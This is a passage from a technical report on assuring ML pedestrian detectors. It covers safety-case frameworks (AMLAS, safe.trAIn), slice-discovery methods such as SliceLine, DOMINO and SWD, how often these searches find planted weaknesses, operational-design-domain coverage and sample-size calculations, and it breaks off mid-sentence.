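Zeller and Schnitzer object that SMIRK's safety argument is huge even for such a restricted ODD, and that it is unclear whether it is complete and detailed enough. Borg and colleagues had already conceded that their case, which has 34 documents and other artefacts, is considerable in size. They claim that it is complete, and they published it so that others could check.

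The two sides may mean different things by "complete". SMIRK has every artefact that AMLAS prescribes, which is easy to verify. Zeller and Schnitzer ask whether those artefacts are enough to establish safety, and the slice results suggest that they are not. The verification results and the erroneous behaviour log do not justify a 22% miss rate for occluded pedestrians, and adding more documents would not fix this.

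The same doubt about completeness applies to safe.trAIn's list of concerns, and using such a list might not shorten the argument.

### Arguing by life cycle or by insufficiency

Schnitzer and colleagues describe AMLAS as generic because it does not presume that AI has particular capabilities or shortcomings. It helps an assessor quickly notice if nobody verified the model independently or recorded how the team collected the data. The German projects started instead from a list of known shortcomings, which makes it easier to notice if nobody dealt with a specific concern such as robustness to occlusion.

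SMIRK shows what each approach contributes. The safe.trAIn method requires separate thresholds for certain adverse conditions, including "partial occlusion". If the SMIRK team had set such a threshold at 7%, the component would have failed, and the team would have had to improve it or justify a different limit. AMLAS allows such a requirement but does not prompt teams to write one. However, the team found the problem with the construction worker because AMLAS requires separate verification data and they had put different figures in each data set. The internal tests had given almost no sign of the problem. A team working from a list of concerns might have recorded the cage as a successful measure against unfamiliar objects, since it rejected every cube and pyramid in the tests.

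The two approaches can be combined, as safe.trAIn did by assigning each concern to the phases of a life cycle partly based on AMLAS. A developer could do the same for slices, using the concerns to decide which slices need requirements and the AMLAS stages to decide who tests them and on which data.

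## What a slice search finds and what it misses

The SMIRK team tested eight slices chosen beforehand. Slice discovery methods test many more and rank them by how badly the model does. Some search through combinations of named attributes, such as "child" and "partly hidden", so they need metadata. Others group images that a neural network represents similarly, which requires no metadata. The two kinds miss different weak slices, so an assessor who reads that an automatic search found five weak slices needs to know which kind of search it was.

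### Searching named attributes

SliceFinder (2019) and SliceLine (2021) work on a table with one row per test object and columns for the object's metadata and whether the model got it right. SliceLine first tests each attribute value on its own as a slice, then each pair of values, and so on to a depth the user sets. SliceFinder differs in how it scores errors, how it handles small slices, and which combinations it skips to save time.

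SliceLine ranks slices by the score

α (*e*ₛ − *e*) / *e* − (1 − α) (*N* − *n*) / *n*

where *e*ₛ is the error rate in the slice, *e* is the overall error rate, *n* is the number of objects in the slice and *N* is the number in the whole data set. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. The user sets the weight α and a minimum slice size. Sujan Gannamaneni and colleagues keep the usual defaults in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*: α is 0.95, and a slice must contain at least 1% of the data.

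With these defaults, a search of pairs ranks the invented detector's real weakness first. Partly hidden children score 7.8, while children as a whole score 1.5 and partly hidden pedestrians score 0.3. That slice only just qualifies, because it has exactly the minimum of 2,000 pedestrians.

The search does worse on the variant that misses 40% of pedestrians with two or more rare attributes. Each pair of rare attributes picks out about 500 pedestrians, which is below the minimum size, so the search never tests it. Lowering the minimum would not help much, because the size penalty would give such a pair a score of about −10, well below the 0.3 of each rare attribute alone. The default settings exclude this weakness before the search begins, and a report that lists only the results would not show that it was excluded.

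### Clustering similar images

Most image collections have no metadata beyond the correct label for each image. Methods such as Spotlight and DOMINO therefore start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each image. Similar images get similar numbers. They then look for clusters of similar images on which the perception model makes many errors.

Spotlight takes its embeddings from the last layers of the model under test, while DOMINO usually takes them from CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, which gives images and texts comparable embeddings. According to *Domino* (2022), the method then fits a statistical model in which each cluster has its own typical embedding, correct answer and model output. A weight determines whether clusters should mainly contain similar images or the same type of error. Finally, DOMINO describes each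 cluster using the closest matches from a large collection of phrases, whereas Spotlight provides no descriptions.

With clustering, nobody has to think of the relevant property in advance. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues ran the method on a standard image classifier that had to recognise cars, and the resulting clusters included car interiors, racing cars and vintage trucks. A similar search might find that the invented detector misses people under umbrellas, even though none of the nine attributes covers umbrellas. But one of the clusters in the car example had no recognisable theme.

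High-error clusters can mislead in the same way as the low-scoring cyclists in the KI Absicherung example, because their images were selected for their errors. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would make the model appear to fail on all such images.

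### Why safety engineers want slices in ODD terms

Gannamaneni and colleagues want slices to follow the dimensions that safety experts use to describe the ODD. Such slices concern properties that the experts consider relevant to safety, and developers can tell from them what further data to collect. A safety engineer can respond to a weakness on "partly hidden children" by lowering the speed limit near parked cars, but it is hard to write an operating restriction for a region of an embedding space. An assessor can also check whether a pedestrian belongs to the slice without running the developer's embedding model. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises a similar objection in medical imaging, where clinicians may not understand groups discovered from embeddings.

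Gannamaneni and colleagues compared three clustering methods, including DOMINO, on CelebA, a public set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 annotated attributes. The model had to recognise that each image showed a person, and it failed on 5.6% of them. DOMINO's worst cluster contained 64% of these failures, which suggests that it had collected errors rather than a particular type of picture. Its descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person". In another of DOMINO's five clusters, the model made slightly fewer errors than average. Gannamaneni and colleagues explain that DOMINO judges performance by the model's class probabilities instead of by counting failures.

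They also measured the overlap between each method's worst cluster and the five worst slices that SliceLine found using the human annotations, dividing the number of images in both groups by the number in either. The overlap was low, from 0.11 to 0.32. This comparison favours searching named attributes, since a method that correctly found a weakness outside the annotated attributes would also get a low score. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this and think that clustering could complement their method if its descriptions improved.

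Their own method has the opposite limitation. They acknowledge that it can only identify weaknesses along the predefined dimensions. Using ODD terms makes the findings easier to use in a safety case, but P1 still has to be shown by other means.

### Labelling with CLIP and correcting the labels

A search by named attributes needs each pedestrian labelled with those attributes, and labelling large data sets by hand is expensive. The Systematic Weakness Detector (SWD) of Gannamaneni and colleagues uses CLIP to assign the labels. For pedestrian data, they cut each person out of the image, and CLIP compares the cutout with texts for the possible values, such as "young" and "adult", and picks the closest as the label. SliceLine then searches the resulting table for weak slices.

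CLIP makes mistakes, and these usually make weak slices look less weak. If many of the people labelled "child" are adults, the detector's good results on adults lower the observed miss rate for "children". SWD tries to undo this. People check a sample of the labels and estimate two precisions: *p*₁, the share of those labelled as having the attribute who really have it, and *p*₀, the share of those labelled as lacking it who really lack it. Let *o*₁ and *o*₀ be the observed error rates in the two labelled groups, and *e*₁ and *e*₀ the error rates for people who really have or lack the attribute. If the detector's errors do not depend on whether the label is right, then

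*o*₁ = *p*₁ *e*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) *e*₀

*o*₀ = (1 − *p*₀) *e*₁ + *p*₀ *e*₀

and solving for the true error rate in the slice gives

*e*₁ = [*p*₀ *o*₁ − (1 − *p*₁) *o*₀] / (*p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1)

Suppose that 60% of the "has the attribute" labels and 95% of the "has not" labels are right, and that the observed error rates are 33% and 5%. The corrected error rate for the slice is

(0.95 × 0.33 − 0.40 × 0.05) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.2935 / 0.55 = 0.534

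or about 53%. The corrected rate for everyone else is 2.5%. The observed difference of 28 percentage points becomes 51 points, because the correction divides it by 0.55.

This division makes the correction unreliable when the labels are poor. At precisions of 0.6 and 0.4, the denominator is zero, because both labelled groups contain the same share of people with the attribute and the labels carry no information about it. SWD discards slices whose denominator is close to zero. In the slices it keeps, uncertainty in the precisions still affects the corrected error rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues check 60 images per attribute value. If 36 of the 60 labels are right, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.72, and the corrected error rate in the example could be between 45% and 67%.

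Checking every pair of attributes by hand would take too long, so SWD estimates the precision of a combination by multiplying the precisions of its single attributes. This assumes that CLIP's mistakes on one attribute are unrelated to its mistakes on the other. That is doubtful for "child" and "partly hidden", because it is harder to judge the age of someone who is mostly behind a car.

The larger problem is that SWD assumes label errors and detector errors are independent, which Gannamaneni and colleagues find is not always true. Their full equation has two extra terms to account for dependence, but SWD leaves them out because estimating them takes a lot of human effort.

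The annotators who entered "adult" for 19 in 20 of the partly hidden children correctly label all 8,000 children in plain view but only 100 of the 2,000 who are partly hidden. All of their "child" labels and 99% of their "adult" labels are right, so a check of label precision would give excellent results. But the observed miss rate among the 8,100 pedestrians labelled as children is only 3.6%, while the true rate for children is 12.4%. The correction leaves the observed rate unchanged because *p*₁ is 1, and it does not account for the 1,900 children labelled as adults.

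### Testing the detector of weaknesses

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested SWD on a synthetic table with the same numbers of rows, attributes and rare attributes as the running example. They made errors more frequent for certain attributes and for one pair of attributes. Single attributes and pairs gave 162 candidate slices, of which about 30 were weak. The researchers then corrupted the labels to three degrees and repeated the test 100 times for each. Label precision was above 80% in the good condition, between 40% and 70% in the medium one and mostly between 10% and 40% in the bad one.

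The search found nearly all the weak slices when the labels were good, with or without the correction. With bad labels, the uncorrected search found only the few slices with the strongest signal. SWD's final version, which merges the corrected and uncorrected lists, still found most of the weak slices but also gave more false alarms. The corrected error rates were either close to the true ones or too high.

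This is good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but weaker evidence about real labels, since the researchers designed the table to have no correlations and corrupted the labels at random. The test also measures detection against the list that the same search produces with perfect labels, so it shows the effect of bad labels but not what the search misses at greater depth. The 30 weak slices are also not 30 separate problems, since a detector that is bad at children will probably be weak on both "children at night" and "children by day". A search could therefore find 29 of the 30 and miss the only one with a different cause.

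On CelebA, the researchers could compare SWD's results with the human annotations. The model often classified people in hats as artefacts, and all seven of SWD's top slices involved hats. They included the six worst slices according to the annotations. Four of the seven show how the correction performed:

| Slice | Observed error with CLIP's labels | Corrected error | Error with human annotations |
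|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

The uncorrected rates are all too low. The corrected rates are too high for six of the seven slices, and for people in hats who are not smiling, the corrected estimate is worse than the uncorrected one. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider overestimates preferable for safety. That is reasonable while developers are looking for weaknesses, but if they later compare an overestimated error rate from before a repair with an accurate one from after it, the repair will look more effective than it was.

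SWD found all of the weak slices among the 60 top-ranked ones, again with some false alarms. Without the correction, the top slice was people with hats and pale skin, which reflected CLIP's difficulty in recognising pale skin. SWD discarded this slice as invalid, which improved the list but does not show that the model does well on the slice.

The researchers then applied SWD to three networks that detect pedestrians in street or railway images. The overall error rates below follow from the published differences:

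| Network and data | Overall error | Worst slice found | Corrected error in that slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN on BDD100k (dashcam images) | 5.7% | Occluded, image not blurry | 22% |
| SETR on Cityscapes (street images) | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10% |
| Panoptic-FCN on RailSem19 (railway images) | 64% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

All three results need careful interpretation. Each of the five worst slices for BDD100k includes "not blurry", although one would expect a detector to do better on sharp images. When people checked the labels, only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" labels were right. The correction for label errors therefore divides any observed difference between the two groups by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which multiplies it by more than five. With 60 images checked per label, the statistical uncertainty in that denominator is about ±0.17, almost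 as large as the denominator. Anyone planning to collect more sharp images should first check these labels by hand.

For Cityscapes, 55% of the checked "dark skin" labels were right, which gives a more stable correction. But Gannamaneni and colleagues describe many of the scenes as grey. If CLIP labels people in shadow as dark-skinned and the network also misses people in shadow, part of the weakness could be due to lighting. A weakness on dark skin and a weakness in shadow would both matter for safety, but they would require different data.

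The 100% error rate for the railway images is probably a capped value, because adding the published difference to the overall error rate gives 110%. The label precisions or the independence assumption must therefore be wrong for this slice, though the network may still be bad at detecting young people.

The search also left out pedestrians who appear small in the image. Gannamaneni and colleagues give sensible reasons: neither people nor CLIP can label a few blurred pixels reliably, distant people are often less urgent to detect, and size would otherwise dominate the results. But some people look small because an obstacle hides most of them. A developer who applied the same filter to the invented test set might remove many of the partly hidden children before the search began.

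### How often searches find planted weaknesses

Researchers measure how often a slice search finds weaknesses they have planted, because nobody has a complete list of a real detector's weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues, for example, selected celebrity photographs in which people with glasses usually wore neckties, and trained a network to recognise neckties. The network was right about almost everyone without a tie, but only about half of the people without a tie who wore glasses. The researchers then ran DOMINO without giving it labels for glasses. The ten most typical images in one of its clusters all showed people with glasses and no tie, so the search had found the planted weakness.

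*Domino* scales this up to 1,235 test cases involving photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The planted weaknesses had three causes: a group was rare in training, a misleading property usually accompanied the correct answer, or a group had many wrong labels. For the trained networks, a group counted as weak if accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower there than elsewhere. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports that DOMINO, the best method in the comparison, identified 36% of the planted weaknesses. These figures date from 2022, and current methods may do better, but they show that a published, carefully designed search can miss most of the weaknesses present.

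Plumb and colleagues examined what makes a weakness hard to find. They trained a network to report whether a synthetic image contained a square, and planted one to three weaknesses by mislabelling certain kinds of training images. They knew every property of the images, so they could confirm that the network had the planted weaknesses and no others. A cluster returned by the search counted towards a weakness if at least 80% of the cluster's images belonged to that weakness. The weakness counted as found if such clusters together contained at least 80% of its images.

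They then repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a public set of everyday scenes. There, a planted weakness might be "zebras" or "elephants with people", and they lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder. The detection rates, also from 2022, were:

| Method | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| DOMINO | 64% | 38% |
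| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Barlow uses a decision tree to find groups with many errors. PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, compresses each embedding to two numbers before clustering.

Every method did much worse on photographs, despite the easier criterion. Plumb and colleagues therefore warn against treating the synthetic rates as estimates for realistic images. The methods were also less likely to detect a weakness when the same network had more of them planted in it, partly because they merged several weaknesses into one cluster. Most methods did worse on narrowly defined weaknesses. A real pedestrian detector may well have more than three weaknesses, and a combination such as "partly hidden child" is narrower than "child".

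Even the rates for photographs may be optimistic for milder weaknesses. In the synthetic experiment, the network failed on almost every image in a planted group, which produces a strong signal. The invented detector's weakness is milder, because it still finds half of the partly hidden children. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether weaknesses planted with wrong labels resemble natural ones. The photographs also contain natural weaknesses that the researchers did not know about, so a cluster that does not match the planted weakness might correspond to a natural one.

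None of these rates applies to SliceLine. If the labels are right, a search that tests every pair will find every weak pair above its size and error thresholds. It misses weaknesses because attributes are missing, labels are wrong, the search is too shallow or the settings are too restrictive, whereas a clustering method can miss a large weakness because the images do not form a separate cluster.

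### Finding a cluster and understanding it

If a clustering method finds a weakness, someone still has to describe it correctly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) studied this step with 15 computer science students. The students examined sets of 20 images, each set chosen by DOMINO, by PlaneSpot or at random from the model's errors. For each set, they described a group of images on which they believed the model did badly.

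The researchers tested each description on other images that matched it. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the whole class. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions. The students' descriptions were correct for 73% of the DOMINO sets, 49% of the PlaneSpot sets and 35% of the random sets. Only DOMINO's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant.

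These figures measure how often people understood what the search had returned. They are not detection rates, because the study did not measure how many weaknesses the methods missed. The number of images in a set that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was correct. One explanation is that the methods select images the model got wrong, and these can share a property on which the model usually does well. Three students also described each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the sets from DOMINO and PlaneSpot.

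Road safety experts might do better than students looking at images of giraffes and broccoli, but these results suggest that hypotheses like the KI Absicherung analyst's about cyclists are often wrong.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks include more methods and more realistic tasks, but they have not produced a consistent detection rate. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tests a new method, MCSD, on 886 of DOMINO's published test cases. MCSD usually comes first, followed by DOMINO, Spotlight and PlaneSpot. Plumb and colleagues had found PlaneSpot to be the best of the last three, so the ranking depends on the benchmark. A developer cannot justify a search just by citing a paper in which the chosen method came first.

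*HiBug2* (2025) presents a method that searches for slices defined by named attributes, such as sitting white teddy bears. It reports that there is no standardised way to evaluate slice discovery, and states that "error slices have no ground truths." That is true of natural weaknesses, but researchers know which weaknesses they planted. The disagreement is about whether planted weaknesses are a good enough substitute. Researchers can directly measure the detection rate only for planted weaknesses, so a safety case has to use them and explain how closely they resemble natural ones.

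*GH-ESD* (2025) examines individual objects within an image, which is closer to a pedestrian detector's task. It also explains that detection rates are hard to compare because a search may split a planted weakness into several slices or merge it with another, and the rate depends on whether researchers count either result as a success. If the planted weakness was "partly hidden children" and a search returns "children", the weakness might count as found under lenient criteria, although this result would lead developers to collect the wrong images.

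Most work in the field therefore reports precision at ten. For each planted weakness, researchers look at the ten most typical images in the best-matching slice and calculate the share that belongs to that weakness. They average this share over all planted weaknesses. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses this measure to compare a new method with DOMINO, Spotlight and HiBug2, among others. DOMINO averaged 0.57 in 2022 on photographs with simulated model errors. This could mean that the search found 57% of the weaknesses perfectly and missed the rest, or that almost six of the ten images belonged to the weakness every time. The measure does not count false alarms, and returning more slices can never lower it, because only the best match counts.

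*CB-SLICE* also measures what share of a planted weakness falls within the matching slice. In the running example, if a slice contained 100 of the 2,000 partly hidden children and all of its ten most typical images showed such children, it would score 100% on precision at ten but only 5% on this second measure. Developers who retrained on that slice would leave out the other 1,900 children. Researchers could derive a detection rate from the two measures together if they stated how much of a weakness a slice must capture, and how pure the slice must be, for the weakness to count as found, but neither average is a detection rate by itself.

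### What a search report must record

For P3, the report must show how good the labels were on the pedestrians who matter. It should record:

- who or what produced each label, including the version of any labelling model and the texts it compared with the images;
- how many labels people checked, and the share that were right, for each attribute and for the combinations on which the safety argument depends;
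- how many pedestrians with an attribute failed to get the label, because high label precision can hide this, as it did for the partly hidden children;
- whether wrong labels are more common among pedestrians whom the detector missed;
- the observed error rates beside the corrected ones, with any slice discarded for poor labels listed as "not assessed".

Checking whether wrong labels and misses occur together requires a sample with many misses. In a random sample of 60 pedestrians, the invented detector would have missed about two, too few for a comparison. Checking the labels of 300 missed and 300 detected pedestrians would be much more informative.

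For P4, the report has to state what another team would need to repeat the search and judge its results: the model and data versions, the search method, the depth, the minimum size, the scoring weights, the error threshold and any pedestrians excluded beforehand. It should also explain how the developers chose the settings, because Plumb and colleagues found that two settings with almost the same average performance differed considerably in how well they found broad and narrow weaknesses.

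A report on a slice search should list every slice the search returned and identify those the developers confirmed on fresh data. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which concerns audits of language models, treats SliceLine's results as candidates until a separate procedure confirms them. It also warns that finding a slice defined by many properties is not evidence that each property contributes to the errors. If a person interpreted the slices, the report should include the images, the person's description and any competing descriptions from colleagues.

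The report should include a measurement of how often the search finds weak slices in the developers' own data. To measure this, someone outside the search team could choose 20 slices and change some of the recorded detections in them to misses. The search team would then run its usual procedure without knowing which slices had changed. The outsider should define the slices using carefully checked attributes, while the search team should use its ordinary labels. Otherwise, the test would leave out the labelling errors that make real weaknesses hard to find.

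If the search found 16 of the 20 planted weaknesses, the measured detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. If it found all 14 weaknesses on single attributes but only two of the six on combinations, 80% would be a poor guide to its chance of finding a weakness on partly hidden children, which combines two attributes. The report should also give the size and error rate of each planted slice and the rule for counting it as found.

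## How much of the operating domain a search covers

A search that finds 16 of 20 planted weaknesses works well on slices that somebody could define with the available labels. It may still have examined only a small part of the ODD. Safety engineers describe how much it examined as its "coverage", a word that can mean three things:

- Coverage of dimensions: how many of the properties that affect the detector's errors have a label in the data. This is P1.
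- Coverage of combinations: how many of the possible combinations of those labels the search examined.
- Coverage of data: how many of those combinations contain enough pedestrians to reveal a raised miss rate. This is P2.

The three kinds of coverage can differ widely for the same search. The invented test set contains 10,000 children, enough to estimate their miss rate, but it has no label for umbrellas. Six well-chosen pedestrians can include every pair of values of the nine attributes, but six are too few to estimate a miss rate. A safety case that reports "98% coverage" therefore has to specify which kind.

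### Where the dimensions come from

Developers can take their attributes from a traffic ontology, the kind of vocabulary that Schwalbe and colleagues recommend starting from. Herrmann and colleagues proposed ontologies for several kinds of road user in 2022, and Gannamaneni and colleagues drew on this work for the search in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. Their dimensions include age, gender, clothing colour and occlusion. A rule such as "male, and more than 90% hidden" then defines a slice.

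Someone has to decide how finely to divide each dimension, for example whether occlusion has two levels or ten. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* reports that there is no guidance on the right level of detail for an ODD, and *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a research survey, finds many open challenges and few established methods. This choice greatly affects the other two kinds of coverage. If each of the nine attributes had three values instead of two, the number of possible slices would rise from 19,682 to 4⁹ − 1 = 262,143. Developers can therefore raise a coverage figure by merging categories, without adding any images.

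The safe.trAIn partners had to write their own vocabulary for railways. Weiß and colleagues distinguish the taxonomy, a hierarchy of measurable conditions that any train might meet (such as weather, infrastructure and speed limits), from the description, which gives the values for one operating environment. Fraunhofer wrote a prototype based on formats used in the car industry, existing railway ontologies and the requirements on the train. Groups of experts discussed it in workshops, and representatives of each group commented on later versions. Railway experts from outside the project then helped turn the taxonomy into DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a published specification for railway ODDs.

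Fraunhofer also built software that translates the labels in an image data set into the taxonomy's terms and plots where the two overlap. This is useful for P1 because a developer can see that the taxonomy contains "umbrella" but the data have no such label. The software cannot reveal a term missing from the taxonomy.

### Evidence that the list is complete

The project's main answer to the second problem is *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, which describes how to define and maintain an ODD and offers evidence for its "sufficient completeness and consistency". Zeller and Schnitzer describe the approach as process-based, with several kinds of evidence. Such evidence can show that suitable experts looked for missing conditions and kept looking as the design changed, but it doesn't estimate how many conditions they missed. The argument also needs a standard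 for "sufficient", because a list of conditions that is sufficient for choosing a test site may be too coarse for dividing pedestrian data into subsets.

Fraunhofer's *Artificial Intelligence* page recommends keeping separate views of the conditions that are possible, expected and currently supported by the system. Comparing them exposes some gaps. Snow is possible on a city street but outside the invented detector's ODD, so the car needs a way to recognise it. Umbrellas are expected and inside the ODD, so the developers need test results for them.

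In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) collected the factors that had proved relevant in their own work on autonomous vehicles, but they do not answer the title's question with a number. They started from a short list by the US road safety agency NHTSA, which includes roadway types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". These other constraints turned out to be extensive and hard to list without experience. The ones involving people include children, injured or drunk people, construction crews, street festivals, funeral processions and civilians directing traffic.

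Koopman and Fratrik sort the factors along four axes: the ODD, the objects and events that the vehicle must respond to, its manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. Developers generally have to deal with every combination of these, either by declaring it outside the intended operation or by making sure that the vehicle handles it. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, since a large fleet will often meet unlikely situations. If each car has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a combination on a given day, a fleet of 100,000 cars will meet it about once every ten days.

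They call their own list "almost certainly incomplete" and say it is meant only to prevent accidents caused by a factor that somebody in the industry already knew about. Checking the nine attributes against such a list is therefore good evidence that the developers did not overlook a known factor, but not evidence about factors that nobody has noticed yet.

Abrecht and colleagues hold that nobody can list every relevant property, and they recommend using the ODD to plan where and when to record, so that details nobody specified enter the data by chance. If developers film in many real streets and in all kinds of weather, their test set will include people under umbrellas even if nobody planned for them. A clustering method might then find a weakness involving umbrellas, or the developers could add an umbrella label later. A simulator, by contrast, mostly contains what somebody put into it.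 Even a complete list would go out of date. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which nobody had foreseen and many data sets lack, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

Another objection is that people may be listing the wrong kinds of conditions. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, argue that a learned model processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions under which it works need not follow human categories. Fog makes it hard for people to see, but may not be what causes the model to fail. They give the example of a piece of street art that a detector labelled as a bus. They fear that relying too heavily on a human description of the domain creates false confidence, and want developers to examine the model itself to find out where it works.

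The objection applies directly to a search over named attributes. If the invented detector fails on a certain background texture, its misses will be scattered over many slices, and searching all 19,682 would not group them. But Ryan and McDermid's most serious example, the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, supports their position less strongly. The automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. "Pushing a bicycle" is an ordinary human category that a longer list of attributes could have included. Ryan and McDermid acknowledge that they don't know how feasible their proposal is, and that someone would have to translate the model's representation of the world into terms that a safety analysis can use.

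Developers can test their list of attributes against the detector's actual errors. They could draw a random sample of missed pedestrians, mix in an equal number of detected ones, and ask people who don't know which is which to describe every image in their own words. If umbrellas appear in 12% of the descriptions of misses and 2% of the others, developers should add umbrellas to the list. This test would not reveal background textures that people fail to notice, but it is much better evidence for P1 than a record of who attended the workshops.

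### Every pair from six pedestrians

Each of the nine attributes can be yes or no, which gives 18 slices with a single attribute. There are 36 ways to choose two attributes and four ways to set each pair, which adds 144 slices. Three attributes add 84 × 8 = 672. A search therefore covers 162 of the 19,682 possible slices if it stops at pairs, and 834 if it stops at triples.

Stopping at pairs covers less than 1% of the possible slices, but this figure exaggerates the gap, because a weakness on a combination often raises the miss rate of the larger slices that contain it, as the partly hidden children did for children as a whole. Most of the deeper slices also contain too few pedestrians to test. Weiß and colleagues report that the slice search in safe.trAIn stopped at four attributes to keep label errors from building up. With nine attributes, a limit of four would allow 2,850 slices, or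 14% of the total.

Combinatorial testing, also called k-way testing, approaches the problem from the other direction. Instead of asking which slices an existing data set contains, it asks for a small set of tests in which every combination of *k* values occurs at least once. Such a set is called a covering array. For pairs of the nine attributes, six pedestrians are enough. The first has none of the attributes. Among the other five, each attribute is true of exactly three people, and no two attributes are true of the same three. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so there are enough for nine attributes. Now take any two attributes:

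- At least one person has both, because two groups of three cannot fit into five people without overlapping.
- At least one person has the first attribute but not the second, and at least one has the second but not the first, because the two groups are the same size but not identical.
- The first pedestrian has neither.

All four combinations therefore occur, for every pair.

This works well for conventional software, where two incompatible settings usually cause the same failure every time they occur together, so one test is enough to expose the fault. A learned detector instead fails some fraction of the time. The six pedestrians include at least one partly hidden child, but the invented detector would find that child half of the time, and the test would then pass. k-way testing guarantees that each combination of *k* values appears in the tests, but not that the tests would reveal a detector's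 weakness on any of them.

### Projection coverage

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapt the idea to learned models by asking for more than one example where it matters. Domain experts give each value of each attribute a weight, and the weights of the values in a combination are normally multiplied to give the minimum number of images for it. For combinations of *k* values, the coverage is

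Σ min(*n*, *w*) / Σ *w*

where *n* is the number of images that show a combination, *w* is the minimum for it, and both sums run over all combinations of *k* values that can occur. Images beyond the minimum do not count, so a million daytime pictures cannot make up for missing night-time ones.

Limiting *k* keeps the number of combinations manageable. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion complete combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. The paper gives the number of triples as 10,260, apparently from multiplying by 9 instead of 27.

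Cheng and colleagues try this on a camera function that detects the car in front. They use six conditions. Weather has three possible values, and the other five conditions, such as whether the lane is straight or curved and whether there is oncoming traffic, have two each. Starting from five images, their program repeatedly picks the new scene that would add the most coverage, and a driving simulator produces an image of it. After six new images, the coverage of pairs reaches 100%. The program leaves out one impossible pair, driving in the second lane of a one-lane road.

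That leaves 69 possible pairs, each of which appears between two and three times on average in the eleven images. The conditions also allow 72 complete combinations, and eleven images can show at most eleven of them. The result is a sensible plan for which scenes to produce first, but it provides almost no evidence about error rates, because every weight in the demonstration is one. Zeller and Schnitzer cite the method among those that can mitigate safe.trAIn's concerns about data quality, but whether it does so depends entirely on the weights.

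Higher weights solve this only if the developers derive them from statistics, and multiplying the weights makes that awkward. A weight of 16 for every value requires 256 images per pair but 4,096 per triple, although the number needed to measure a miss rate hardly depends on how many attributes define the slice. Cheng and colleagues also allow using the largest weight instead of the product. With a weight of 250 for every value, the minimum would then be 250 images for any number of attributes.

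Full projection coverage guarantees that every possible combination of *k* values has its minimum number of images, but it doesn't guarantee this for combinations of *k* + 1 values. Koopman and Fratrik warn that a combination of factors can have dangerous effects even if developers have dealt with each factor individually.

### How many pedestrians a slice needs

Suppose a detector misses 10% of all pedestrians, and its developers want to notice any slice in which it misses 15%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm for a slice whose true rate is 10%, and want an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of flagging a slice whose true rate is 15%. The number of pedestrians they need in the slice is approximately

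*n* = [ (*z*α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ]²

where *p*₀ is 0.10 and *p*₁ is 0.15. The values *z*α and *z*β come from the normal distribution, and are 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate in a one-sided test and 0.842 for 80% power. This gives

*n* = [ (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 250

The gap between the two rates enters as a square, so a gap half as wide needs roughly four times as many pedestrians.

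The calculation covers one slice. If the developers test 162 slices, all with a true rate of 10%, they should expect about eight false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. The value *z*α rises to about 3.42, and *n* to about 700. A deeper search needs a stricter correction:

| Attributes per slice, up to | Slices tested | Pedestrians needed in each | Pedestrians in the rarest slice | Test set needed to fill the rarest slice |
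|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 510 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 162 | 700 | 500 | 280,000 |
| 3 | 834 | 850 | 25 | 6.8 million |
| 4 | 2,850 | 950 | 1 | 150 million |

The rarest slices combine attributes that are each true of only 5% of pedestrians. Testing 2,850 slices instead of 18 less than doubles the number of pedestrians needed. Rarity is the main obstacle, because each additional rare attribute divides the available data by 20, assuming the attributes are independent. Recording more ordinary traffic is an impractical way to fill slices with three rare attributes, but staging them is feasible, since 850 pedestrians would be enough for one such slice. The developers would then have to exclude the staged pictures from the overall miss rate or give them less weight, because pedestrians with rare attributes appear far more often in them than on the road.

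An overall coverage figure can hide the shortage. Suppose the developers require 700 pedestrians for each of the 144 pairs, and only the six pairs of rare attributes fall short, with 500 each. Projection coverage is then

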